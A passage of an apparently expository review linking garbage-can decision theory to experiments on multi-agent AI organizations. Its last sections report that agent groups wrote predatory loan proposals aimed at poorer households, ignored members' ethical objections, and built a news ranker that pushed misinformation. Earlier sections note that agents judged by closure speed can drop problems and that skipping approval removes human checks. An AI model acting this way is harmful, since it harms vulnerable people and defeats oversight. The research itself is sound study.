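| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Heavier loads also slowed decisions. A choice stayed open for about two periods on average under a light load and 4.6 under a heavy one. Participants and problems tended to move together from one choice to the next, so a member of such an organization would seem to keep meeting the same problems in slightly different settings.

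Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. In organizations with a hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that came up early were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones that came up early. Where access was hierarchical, participants solved between 44% and 48% of the problems that were important or arrived early, but only 25% of the unimportant problems that arrived late, although nobody had programmed the simulation to prioritize problems this way.

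One simulated arrangement is especially relevant to groups of agents with fixed assignments. When each participant could work on only one choice but problems could attach to any choice, the organization made virtually every decision put before it and used little energy, but solved virtually no problems. A manager who judged it by the number of decisions made would therefore overrate its performance.

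### The gap between the program and the theory

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its participants move together. When every choice is open to everyone, they all compare the same gaps by the same rule and go to the same choice, and the problems go with them. This is nearly the opposite of the verbal theory, in which loosely connected streams meet by chance. In the department above, the members left along with the problems, so the program appointed the new head in a period when nobody was working on the appointment.

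Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that the critics' plan for rescuing the theory was alien to the spirit of the original work. He defended having people and problems move together as a way to convey that members of an organization often keep meeting the same problems without solving them. But this defence weakens one of the model's best-known results, because if the programmers made people and problems move together, the simulation provides no evidence that they would do so in an organization without such a rule.

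Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, accepted the criticism and rebuilt the model to match the verbal theory. In their version, participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems are separate objects that move at random over a grid. When a participant, an opportunity and a solution land on the same square with no problem there, the program records a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the participants solve it when they have enough energy and a good enough solution. Otherwise they are stuck until an opportunity takes the problem away.

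Five of the original conclusions held in this version. Most decisions were made by oversight, harder problems made the organization less efficient, many problems stayed unsolved for a long time, and the most important opportunities were the least likely to solve problems. Participants also kept meeting the same problems, even though this version, unlike the original, had no rule that made them move together. In one set of runs, about 63% of a participant's encounters with problems were repeats, compared with 13% for opportunities and 16% for solutions. Three other conclusions did not hold, including the claim that participants solve important problems first.

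Fioretti and Lomi explain that oversight is prevalent because three things land on one square by chance more often than four do. This makes the result robust for any organization where problems and people meet at random. If an orchestrator hands each problem to an agent with the means to solve it, the calculation no longer applies.

*Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012), by two of the critics, presents three new versions of the model, in which agents have preferences, limited attention and a tendency to make mistakes. Short-run behaviour could be quite chaotic, but over longer periods the models gave systematic predictions, which depended on how much the agents' preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to and how often they erred. In one version, the timing of events produced its own order, but only when the agents' preferences already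 supplied some intentional order. Timing and intention may therefore work together, and an organization could show both kinds of order.

As the disagreements among these programs show, a simulation establishes what follows from its assumptions, including consequences that nobody would have worked out by hand. It can also show that an assumption is unnecessary, as Fioretti and Lomi did with lockstep movement. It can't show whether real organizations satisfy its assumptions. In Cohen and colleagues' simulation of a large, rich university facing its first budget cuts, the share of decisions that resolved problems fell from 68% to 21%. But they had assumed the university's structure before and after the cuts, and they claimed only some face validity for the result.

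### People in the participants' place

One experiment has tested the 1972 rule against human behaviour. For *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) recruited 64 people and put them in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of ten periods, with eight choices and sixteen problems in each round. The screen showed how much effort each choice still needed and how much the group had spent on it. In each period, every member picked one choice without knowing what the others would pick, while the computer moved the problems by the original rule. The experimenters paid members according to how many problems their group solved, so nobody gained by working against the others.

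| | People | Original rule | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made, of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Made by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

People picked the choice closest to a decision, as the model assumes, 57% of the time, and the one furthest away 34% of the time. They did slightly better than simulated participants who followed the original rule, but simulated participants who picked at random solved twice as many problems as either. The human groups didn't improve over the ten rounds. In interviews, members said that unsuccessful players kept changing their approach, which confused everyone else.

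This experiment comes closest in this literature to testing what a shared objective does. Each group had one goal, a fixed membership and the same display, yet most of its decisions solved no problems. The computer moved the problems, which built part of this pattern into the task, so the result doesn't reflect only how people behave. The experiment also had no orchestrator, which could have told all four members where to go.

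Knudsen and colleagues conclude that a variety of approaches helps a group coordinate when nobody can predict what will come up. Their further simulations only partly support this. Groups solved more problems as more of their members always went for the hardest choice, so some of the advantage may come from that rule rather than from variety.

Bendor and colleagues' criticism of lockstep movement may apply less to AI staff than to a university faculty. In the experiment, even paid volunteers with a common goal departed from the rule more than two times in five, so lockstep movement describes a faculty poorly. It could better describe copies of one model that are all instructed to finish whatever is nearest completion.

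### Organized anarchy with AI staff

Cohen and colleagues identified three features of an organized anarchy: problematic preferences, unclear technology and fluid participation. They thought every organization has these features part of the time. AI staff would affect each one differently.

An organization has problematic preferences if its aims are vague or inconsistent and it discovers what it wants by acting. If agents worked from one written objective, rivalry among staff would no longer contribute to this problem, but the people who write the objective still would. Two directors may disagree about whether growth or profit comes first, and a manager who asks for better customer service may learn only from the first attempt that she wanted fewer calls.

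Less conflict between preferences would change the decisions predicted by Bendor and Shotts's models, but not those predicted by the 1972 program, because its participants have no preferences. In that program, flight and oversight come entirely from the way people and problems move between choices, so agreement about goals can't remove them.

Unclear technology means that members don't understand how their own organization gets results and rely on trial and error. AI staff could considerably reduce this uncertainty for work they can check. For example, agents writing software can run tests after each change and search the records of earlier attempts. But on a question such as whether a lower price will win back customers, they may know no more than the people they replaced. And if an agent takes over from a clerk who followed a written procedure, and handles the same cases in a way nobody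 specified, managers understand their organization less than before, even if its results improve.

More capable staff wouldn't necessarily end garbage can decision-making either. If agents found solutions so easily that the program's coefficient rose from 0.6 to 1, effective energy would rise from 66 units to 110, and a heavy load of 66 would use 60% of it. That is only slightly easier than the original moderate load, which used 67% and still led to 70% of choices being made by flight or oversight.

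Participation is fluid when members shift their attention between matters and the people deciding a matter change before it is settled. Designers of AI organizations have the most freedom here. An orchestrator can keep one agent on a problem without interruption until it is solved. It can also start a new agent for every task and shut it down afterwards, making turnover faster than in a university. A stored record might let a new agent continue the work smoothly if the record contains what the agent needs and the agent uses it.

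Keeping agents in place isn't enough if problems can still move between choices. The arrangement in which nearly every decision was made and almost nothing was solved had a fixed participant for each choice. In the original program, tying each problem to one choice worked better because it prevented flight, in which problems leave one choice for another. But problems waited longer before they were attached to any choice, and decisions were usually slower. For an AI organization, the equivalent would be a rule that no agent may close a task or pass it on while a problem recorded under it remains open.

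Fioretti and Lomi found the opposite: specialized access sharply increased the number of unsolved problems. The difference probably comes from random movement, because a problem that can be solved at only one opportunity may never reach it by chance. An orchestrator that delivers problems directly would avoid this, but it would first have to identify which choice each problem belongs to.

Removing the anarchy may also make it harder for an organization to find a good strategy. *Conflict, Chaos, and the Art of Institutional Design* reports, from another agent-based simulation, that conflict and changing participation can help executives search for one under some conditions. An organization that always takes the best small improvement may settle on a strategy that beats every nearby alternative but is much worse than a distant one. A chaotic decision can move it off that strategy. If AI staff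 all consistently pursued one objective, the organization would lose this accidental source of exploration, and the designers of the AI staff would have to provide another.

### Data scientists, domain experts and generative AI

Two simulations have added AI to the garbage can model, though as something that people build or consult rather than as staff. The first came out of Joshi and Chakraborty's study of three large banks, *AI in the Garbage Cans*, which drew on 600 hours of observation and 67 formal interviews from 2018 to 2020. Bank managers began with a business problem and looked for an efficient solution, while data scientists began with patterns in the data and treated what they found as solutions to problems the bank might have. The data scientists were thus working full-time to supply the model's stream of solutions.

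In the simulation, each decision-maker has one of two dominant styles of reasoning, and clashes between the styles waste some of the energy the group puts into a problem. More conflict leaves less energy for solving the problem because the programmers assumed it would. The results also include a random term for other waste, which was larger than the waste from conflict in four of the five problems listed. The bank study makes the two styles believable, but the simulation adds little evidence about how much harm their conflict does.

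*Data Scientists in the Garbage Cans* (Joshi, Chakraborty and Zbaracki, 2025) extended the garbage can model in four phases and added generative AI as a mediator between managers and data scientists. Adding data scientists lowered the share of decisions that resolved problems and raised the shares made by oversight and flight. The researchers also separated people's roles from their ways of reasoning, so that a manager, for example, might start from the data. This produced more novelty but made coordination harder, which reduced effectiveness when participants were misaligned. Generative AI helped participants converge when their diversity was moderate, but not when it was extreme.

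An organization staffed only by agents could avoid the first of these difficulties, because the same model can start from a problem or from the data, as instructed. But many designers give agents different roles, and pairing an agent told to look for patterns with one told to fix faults would recreate the two groups from the bank. Joshi and colleagues give some reason to expect a mediating agent to help if the roles aren't too far apart. However, they assumed how the mediator behaves, and a real language model might also lead people to agree on the wrong answer.

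### Faster work and growing queues

Speed alone has no effect in the 1972 program, though the prediction of unplanned outcomes relies partly on it. The program's twenty periods have no fixed length, so they could last twenty months or twenty seconds and produce the same decisions. Those decisions depend instead on how much work arrives compared with the energy available to do it.

Glynn, Greve and Rao, in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, make this relation exact by treating problems as a queue. Problems arrive at random, and whoever is free first takes the next one. Most take little time to solve, but a few take very long. For a single problem solver, with λ problems arriving a day on average and a capacity of μ, the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution is

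$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If 8 problems arrive a day and the organization can handle 10, a problem stays open for half a day on average. If AI staff multiply the capacity by 100 and arrivals also grow a hundredfold, to 800 a day against a capacity of 1,000, the average falls to 0.005 days, or about seven minutes. The organization is equally congested in both cases, with a load of 80% and an average of four open problems.

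The result is quite different if arrivals grow slightly more than capacity. If 1,040 problems arrive each day and the agents can solve only 1,000, the backlog grows without limit and reaches about 1,200 after thirty days. The agents themselves could cause this by creating new problems, such as faults in code or requests to one another. If 800 problems a day come from outside and the agents create 24 more for every hundred they solve, solving 1,000 adds 240 and brings the total to 1,040. If they created fewer than 20 per hundred, they would keep up.

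Copies of one AI model can stand in for one another, an advantage that large human organizations often lack. If ten specialists each receive 8 problems a day and can each solve 10, a problem takes half a day on average, including the wait. If all ten can handle any problem and draw on a common queue, the average falls to about 0.12 days with the same staff and workload. Glynn and colleagues argue that many organizations specialize without noticing how much waiting it causes. They also found that passing a problem along a chain of specialists makes the total time more predictable, but they did not account for the time and information lost in handoffs.

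Requiring a person's approval can cancel most of the gain in speed. Suppose agents that can solve 1,000 problems a day receive 800, and a manager who can approve 810 solutions a day must approve each one. On average, the agents take 0.005 days per problem, while approval takes 0.1 days, twenty times as long. If the manager can approve only 700 a day, unapproved solutions pile up at 100 a day however fast the agents become. Letting agents skip approval for some solutions shortens the queue, but nobody then checks whether those solutions serve the organization's goals.

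An overloaded organization can also keep its queue short by dropping problems. In Glynn and colleagues' model, this makes the average time per problem shorter and more predictable, but the organization solves fewer problems. Their example is a telephone operator who is paid by the number of calls and disconnects a caller with a difficult request, pretending it was an accident. If 1,040 problems arrive each day and the organization can solve 1,000, the backlog stays steady only if at least 40 problems a day leave unsolved. An organization that judged its AI agents by how quickly they closed tasks would record the shorter times as an improvement.

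## Experiments that give AI agents a plan, roles or a hierarchy

Programmers decide how the participants in a simulation behave, whereas experimenters can give a group of real AI agents a plan, roles or a leader and see whether the group acts accordingly. Most experimenters have recorded only how well the group did its task, which is an indirect measure of deliberate choice. A few have also compared what agents planned with what they did.

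### Stated plans and enforced plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had language models write a plan for a task and then attempt the task. The tasks involved using websites, repairing software and doing chores in a simulated household. Each agent could see its plan but chose its actions one at a time, so it was free to depart from it. A program counted a plan as kept only if every step it could score appeared among the agent's actions in the planned order, though the agent could do other things in between.

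On three of the four sets of tasks, agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the task and the model. On the fourth, a set of website tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. They kept to longer plans less often: in the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

It is hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A single skipped step also counts as a broken plan, even if the agent had found that the step was unnecessary.

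Oota and colleagues then built the plans into the software that runs the agent, so that the software determined which step came next. These are the results for one model, DeepSeek-V4, on the household tasks:

| How the agent worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44% |
| Written plan, not enforced | 48% |
| Enforced plan, never revised | 56% |
| Enforced plan, revised along the way | 63% |
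| Orchestrator gives subgoals to workers | 84% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 92% |

Showing the agent a plan without enforcing it made little difference. On software repair, it slightly lowered this model's success rate, from 38% to 36%. On the household tasks, every enforced arrangement did better, but the plan that allowed no revision helped least. That plan is the most deliberate arrangement in the table by Mintzberg and Waters's conditions. The most successful arrangement ran several plans and kept whichever turned out best, so nobody chose the winning plan beforehand. It also made more attempts than the others, which probably explains much of its lead, since the orchestrator and its workers reached 96% when they could retry. Ratings of plan quality barely correlated with success (0.18 or less).

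Agents seem to follow a plan more often when an orchestrator gives them one step at a time. *OptAgent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about a building's energy use. Its orchestrator writes a plan that names the specialist agent, the tool and the settings for each step. Specialists followed the plan in 82.7% of 2,650 test cases. *OptAgent* compared planned with actual tool use and didn't require a whole list of steps to appear in order, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Oota and colleagues' percentages. The specialists also had an easier job, since none had to follow a long plan alone.

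When specialists didn't follow the plan, they usually left out a tool, and their accuracy fell considerably. The scoring partly guaranteed this result, because the researchers measured accuracy against a list of expected tools and steps. A specialist that left out an expected tool lost points whether or not the user's question needed it. Specialists that kept the tools but changed the settings scored somewhat higher than those that followed the plan exactly. Specialists followed the plan less often when they ran on larger models than the orchestrator. All the models were small or old by 2026 standards, so the compliance rate may not hold for current ones.

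In the same tests, the agents used only 22% of the expected tools when the orchestrator had to read every tool's description and write the whole plan in one pass. They used 69% when it picked the agents and tools first and filled in the details afterwards, and 64% when it set only goals and let the specialists choose their tools. This last arrangement, which is close to an umbrella strategy, was nearly as accurate as the two-stage plan but took about a third more time.

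### Central, decentralized and independent groups

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, three agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralized group, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree. In a centralized group, an orchestrator divides the task among three agents and checks their work, for up to five rounds. A hybrid group also has an orchestrator, but its agents can message one another.

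The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of nine models, these five arrangements and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so the members of a group had to share the amount a single agent had to itself. The table shows the relative difference between each group's success rate and the single agent's. For example, +81% in the first row means the group's success rate was 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for the single agent.

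| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On the sixth set, which had tasks at a computer's command line, independent agents gained 2% and centralized groups lost 19%. Across all tasks and groups, the average change was −0.3%.

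The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and regulations while another searches company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. The crafting tasks are harder to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in place and crafted the wall. A centralized group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. This group had an explicit plan and acted on it. It failed because the orchestrator divided a task that was better left to one agent, so its failure doesn't count against deliberate choice.

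The gains in financial analysis are also weak evidence for central planning. Groups without an orchestrator gained nearly as much as groups with one, and agents that never exchanged messages still gained 57%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several agents work on the question, and at most a modest part came from planning their work.

The losses in the table partly reflect how little computing each agent could use under equal budgets, so an organization that gives every agent a full budget might avoid some of them. But if a study lets groups use more computing than the single agent, any gain from the extra computing will look like a gain from organization. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports this second point. It reports tests of five group arrangements on questions that require linking several facts. With equal reasoning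 budgets, one agent matched or beat the groups unless it had trouble using all the text it was given.

Whether the orchestrator or the workers should have the better model seems to depend on the task. In *OptAgent*, the result depended largely on the orchestrator's ability, and small specialists did nearly as well as large ones. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized groups doing web research, the groups with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better in all three model families. A likely reason is that an orchestrator's plan matters less when the workers must decide more for themselves. *OptAgent*'s questions about buildings required a known sequence of tools, which a good plan could specify, but a web researcher has to choose each step based on what the last page contained.

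### What the error figures measure

In the best-known result from Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized groups 4.4 times. Decentralized groups come out at 7.8 and hybrid groups at 5.1. These numbers are estimates, made from the agents' traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They can't be multiples of the failure rate, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

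At the level of whole tasks, the amplification is the ratio of the two failure rates:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{group}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a group's failure rate to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. On their overall averages, the single agent completed 46.6% of tasks, independent groups 37.0% and centralized groups 46.3%, which gives ratios of 1.18 for independent groups and 1.01 for centralized ones. An orchestrator's checking therefore seems to reduce failures moderately, not fourfold.

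The trace-level figure for independent agents is also hard to interpret. Agents that never communicate can't misunderstand one another, and the researchers' classification of errors lists no coordination failures for them. The classification is more useful for comparing the other groups. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8% in centralized groups, 3.2% in decentralized ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents took direction from an orchestrator while also dealing with their peers. Orchestrators did help agents keep track of what had been established earlier, which bears directly on carrying out a plan. The rate of errors of this kind was 8.3% in centralized groups and between 15.8% and 25.2% in the baseline.

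### How far the results carry over

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to predict how well a given arrangement of agents would do. It accounts for 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting, or 41% with a different measure of the models' ability. A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so their measurements of coordination add very little. The full formula works better for choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one in 87% of the held-back cases, although these came from the same six sets of tasks as the cases used for fitting.

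The researchers consider their most reliable finding to be that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold matched 94% of the model and task combinations in software repair and command-line work, but the statistics are weaker than this suggests because there were only six sets of tasks. The strictest check supports the finding that groups also do better on tasks where a single agent does well, but not the separate term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents.

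For all three newer models tested (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), the formula wrongly predicted that hybrid groups would be best at web research. The best group still beat the single agent, by 48% to 45% for GPT-5.2, 50% to 36% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 48% to 34% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Organization therefore still helped with better models, though it helped least for GPT-5.2, which had the strongest single agent.

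In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested fixed workflows of one, three, five and seven agents on command-line tasks. The three-agent version had a solver, a tester and a summarizer. Larger versions added agents to explore the problem and approve the result, and the seven-agent version also separated planning from doing. Accuracy rose with more agents only if the underlying model was capable enough, and it was highest with five. The seven-agent version did worse partly because runs hit time limits, so its lower accuracy isn't good evidence against having a separate planner.

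Sander and colleagues also ran each workflow several times and found that results remained inconsistent from run to run at every size. If the same agents in the same workflow complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, the workflow hasn't determined the outcome. This variation also makes it harder to test whether an outcome depends on the order of events.

### A fixed order with self-chosen roles

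Somebody designed the structure of all these groups. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, varied how much of the structure agents could choose themselves, in more than 25,000 runs with eight models and 4 to 256 agents. In the most successful arrangement, agents worked one after another in a fixed order. Each saw everything that earlier agents had produced, then chose its own role or decided not to take part.

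| Arrangement | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, self-chosen roles | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator assigns roles | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Agents announce roles, then decide | 0.510 | – |
| All agents choose at once | 0.503 | – |

Dochkina reports that the fixed order beat full autonomy by 44% in the small pilot (left-hand column) and central coordination by 14% in the larger experiment (right-hand column). With two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the fixed order beat central coordination by about 12%. In the pilot, the coordinator also beat full autonomy, by 27%, so the results don't support the idea that agents do best without any imposed structure.

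A language model scored all the answers, and no people checked the scores. It gave each answer one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score is the total divided by 16. Scores of 0.875 and 0.767 therefore correspond to 14 points and about 12.3. Dochkina acknowledges that language-model judges may prefer longer answers. The tasks were synthetic, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, so nobody could test whether the plans would work.

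Another difficulty with attributing the result to self-chosen roles is that agents in the fixed order could read their predecessors' finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked at the same time and couldn't. The advantage may come entirely from what the agents could see. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to assign roles to agents that also work in sequence and read one another's output. Dochkina attributes the success of the fixed order largely to the information it provides, which fits the result from team theory that agents coordinate more easily when they can all see the relevant state.

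Weaker models did worse when they could organize themselves. In a separate comparison with eight agents, free choice of roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% over fixed roles but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Dochkina concludes that self-organization requires a capable model. However, GLM-5 was also among the models that did better with the fixed order and self-chosen roles than with a coordinator. It apparently had much more trouble choosing roles in a looser arrangement than when it could build on finished work.

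Some hierarchy formed without instructions. Dochkina measured its depth as the longest chain of agents that depended on one another's work. Depth grew from 1 to 2 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents, and it averaged 1.56 on the hardest tasks and 1.22 on the easiest. In another set of runs, where agents had lasting skill profiles, depth stayed at 1 regardless of group size. These structures are very shallow, and an agent that uses another's draft isn't its subordinate, so the measure doesn't show a chain of command.

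The groups also changed constantly. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names across the runs, and in groups of 256, about 45% of the agents did nothing. Quality was no better with 256 agents than with 64, but these were the easiest tasks, where scores were already close to the maximum.

In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, the fixed order is a process strategy. The designer sets the goal and the procedure, and the division of work emerges from the agents' choices. That division may well depend on who goes first, since each agent fits its role around the earlier ones. Dochkina kept the order fixed, so the experiment can't show whether a different order would have changed the answer or only the names of the roles that produced it.

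### A chief executive for a group of agents

A leader might matter more in a large project where agents depend on one another's work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers told some groups only to form teams and work together. They gave others a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In a third version, they made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

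All three versions produced bad games, with little difference between them. The games didn't run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible. This is evidence that appointing a leader isn't enough to produce a good game, but it is weaker evidence about whether a leader makes a group follow a plan, because differences in coordination are hard to detect when every game is bad. Anthropic measured coordination separately, but it published those figures as averages over the three versions, and they don't show how often agents carried out the chief executive's assignments.

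The choice of model made much more difference. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. Groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, merged a large share of their changes while also sharing a substantial amount of work.

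Working apart removes one way timing can affect the result, but it doesn't give the agents a common plan, and the parts of a game also need to fit together. A manager who saw only that 80 agents were merging their changes smoothly could think the agents were coordinating when they just weren't in contact.

The differences between models suggest that how they coordinate depends partly on training. Researchers can also train models to coordinate directly. In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act both as an organizer that hands out parts of a problem and as the workers that solve them. They rewarded it for correct answers and for doing work in parallel. The model learned when to divide a problem, so the researchers planned the incentives but not the particular structure it used.

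### Dividing the search for software flaws

Anthropic also tested a task in which agents depend much less on one another. It gave 45 agents identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and genuine. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on a part of the code that the researchers assigned.

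With Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 10 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 while producing 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But the coordinating agents could search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within those directories, given the tokens each used. Each method also found flaws that the other missed, and only 12 turned up in both searches.

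The coordinating agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw, although they had identical instructions and no assigned specialties. Their division of labour therefore emerged as they pursued a deliberately chosen goal. The experiment doesn't show that such agents could carry out a joint plan, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't hinder another agent's search of the next.

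## Experiments on whether a shared goal survives inside a group of agents

Each of the agents searching for software flaws could succeed alone, but most organizations have to combine their members' work into one product that respects limits on the whole, such as the law. Researchers can test whether a group keeps to such limits by giving the same task to a single agent and to a group running on the same model. The single agent sees the whole task, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the unitary rational actor. If an AI organization acts like a single mind, the group should produce much the same results as the single agent.

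### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). In ten of them, the agents work for a consultancy and write a proposal for a client. Each scenario resembles conduct that a US federal agency has taken action against, such as cheating on emissions tests. One client is a bank that wants to raise its profit from consumer loans by 25% within 18 months. The bank mentions in its request that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. Managers, specialists and interns discuss the request by email, and a communications director writes the proposal.

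The other two tasks are software projects. A project manager divides the work among coding agents, which approve one another's parts. One team builds a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false articles tend to attract more views. The other builds a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Neither program can meet both its business and safety targets, so the agents have to choose how much of each to give up.

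Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs on new data. Language models scored the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics. The ethics score measures how closely the proposals follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its Claude models should behave. It therefore shows whether agents keep to the standards their developer trained them on, which is a narrower question than whether they behave ethically.

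With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, both in the consultancy and in each software project. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of this gap came from refusals, which were more common among single agents and usually earn close to the top ethics score. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions.

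Language models may reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know which system had written each one and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and organizations' proposals 0.38, while the language models gave 0.85 and 0.42. The human ratings varied more, so the gap was 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 1.74 for the language models. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how closely raters would have agreed.

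Because playing a role might also change how a model behaves, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and told it to imagine a discussion among them before writing. The gap still appeared, so the role descriptions alone probably didn't cause it.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but the two OpenAI models generally didn't. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its organizations couldn't score much lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations barely functioned. OpenAI didn't train either model on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also scored GPT proposals against OpenAI's published guidelines. Against those guidelines, single agents did better than organizations in only some scenarios, including the bank's, where they led by 1.4 points.

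### How constraints and objections disappear

The agents' transcripts point to two ways an organization loses a standard that all its members hold. The first is task decomposition. A manager divides a broad request into narrow assignments, and any limits it leaves out of an assignment tend to be lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only had to project revenue or search the web did not mention them. In the news project, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

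Objections also don't spread. When an agent emailed its concerns to colleagues, they ignored it and then left it out of later emails. If an agent refused to take part, the rest carried on without it, so its refusal never reached the communications director. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One agent that had written a fairly balanced method for ranking articles still approved a colleague's strategy that maximized misinformation.

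In another run of the news project, the team's documentation listed minimizing the spread of misinformation as a goal. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which gave each article a priority:

$$\text{priority} = 0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

This formula puts the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. The formula would suit a list of articles for fact-checkers to examine, so the coding agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. The formula also leaves out how many views an article is likely to get, so the team's high business score was apparently accidental, as was the misinformation. The team's recommendations attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's, only because false articles in this collection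 are popular.

Shen and colleagues say the contradiction arose because neither agent had seen the other's work. But both had access to the same codebase, so either could have found the problem by reading the other's file.

### Whether anyone decided to drop the standard

The outcome of the news project was clearly unintended. The team had written down its goal before the program ran, the program did the opposite, and the transcripts show no agent choosing this. One such mistake would be an accident, but the drop in ethics scores recurred across many runs and very different scenarios, so it is a pattern, which Mintzberg and Waters require of an emergent strategy.

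The consultancy is harder to judge. For the bank, one organization proposed targeting areas where household incomes were below $45,000 and designing loans that customers would keep refinancing. Some agents had raised ethical concerns, which became a plan to document business reasons that the bank could show to regulators. The communications director wrote the proposal, so at least one agent saw all of it, but that agent may never have decided to set the constitution aside. Specialists supplied figures, other agents added caveats instead of refusing, and the director combined what it received into a proposal that, read alone, might look like the work of a single cynical author.

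Every member had the same training, but training gives an agent a tendency to respond to what it sees. An agent asked for a revenue forecast may see nothing to object to. A deliberate choice requires a shared intention, which is different from shared training. The experiment therefore gives some support to Hanson's argument that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly.

The organization gave the bank more of what it wanted than a single agent did. Given the same request, the single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed financial education and clearer fees instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business, compared with the organization's 2.5 and 5.5. The organization's proposal was therefore more deliberate than the single agent's if judged by the client's intention, but less so if judged by the developer's. A low ethics score doesn't by itself show that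 an outcome was unplanned.

### Making one agent responsible for the whole

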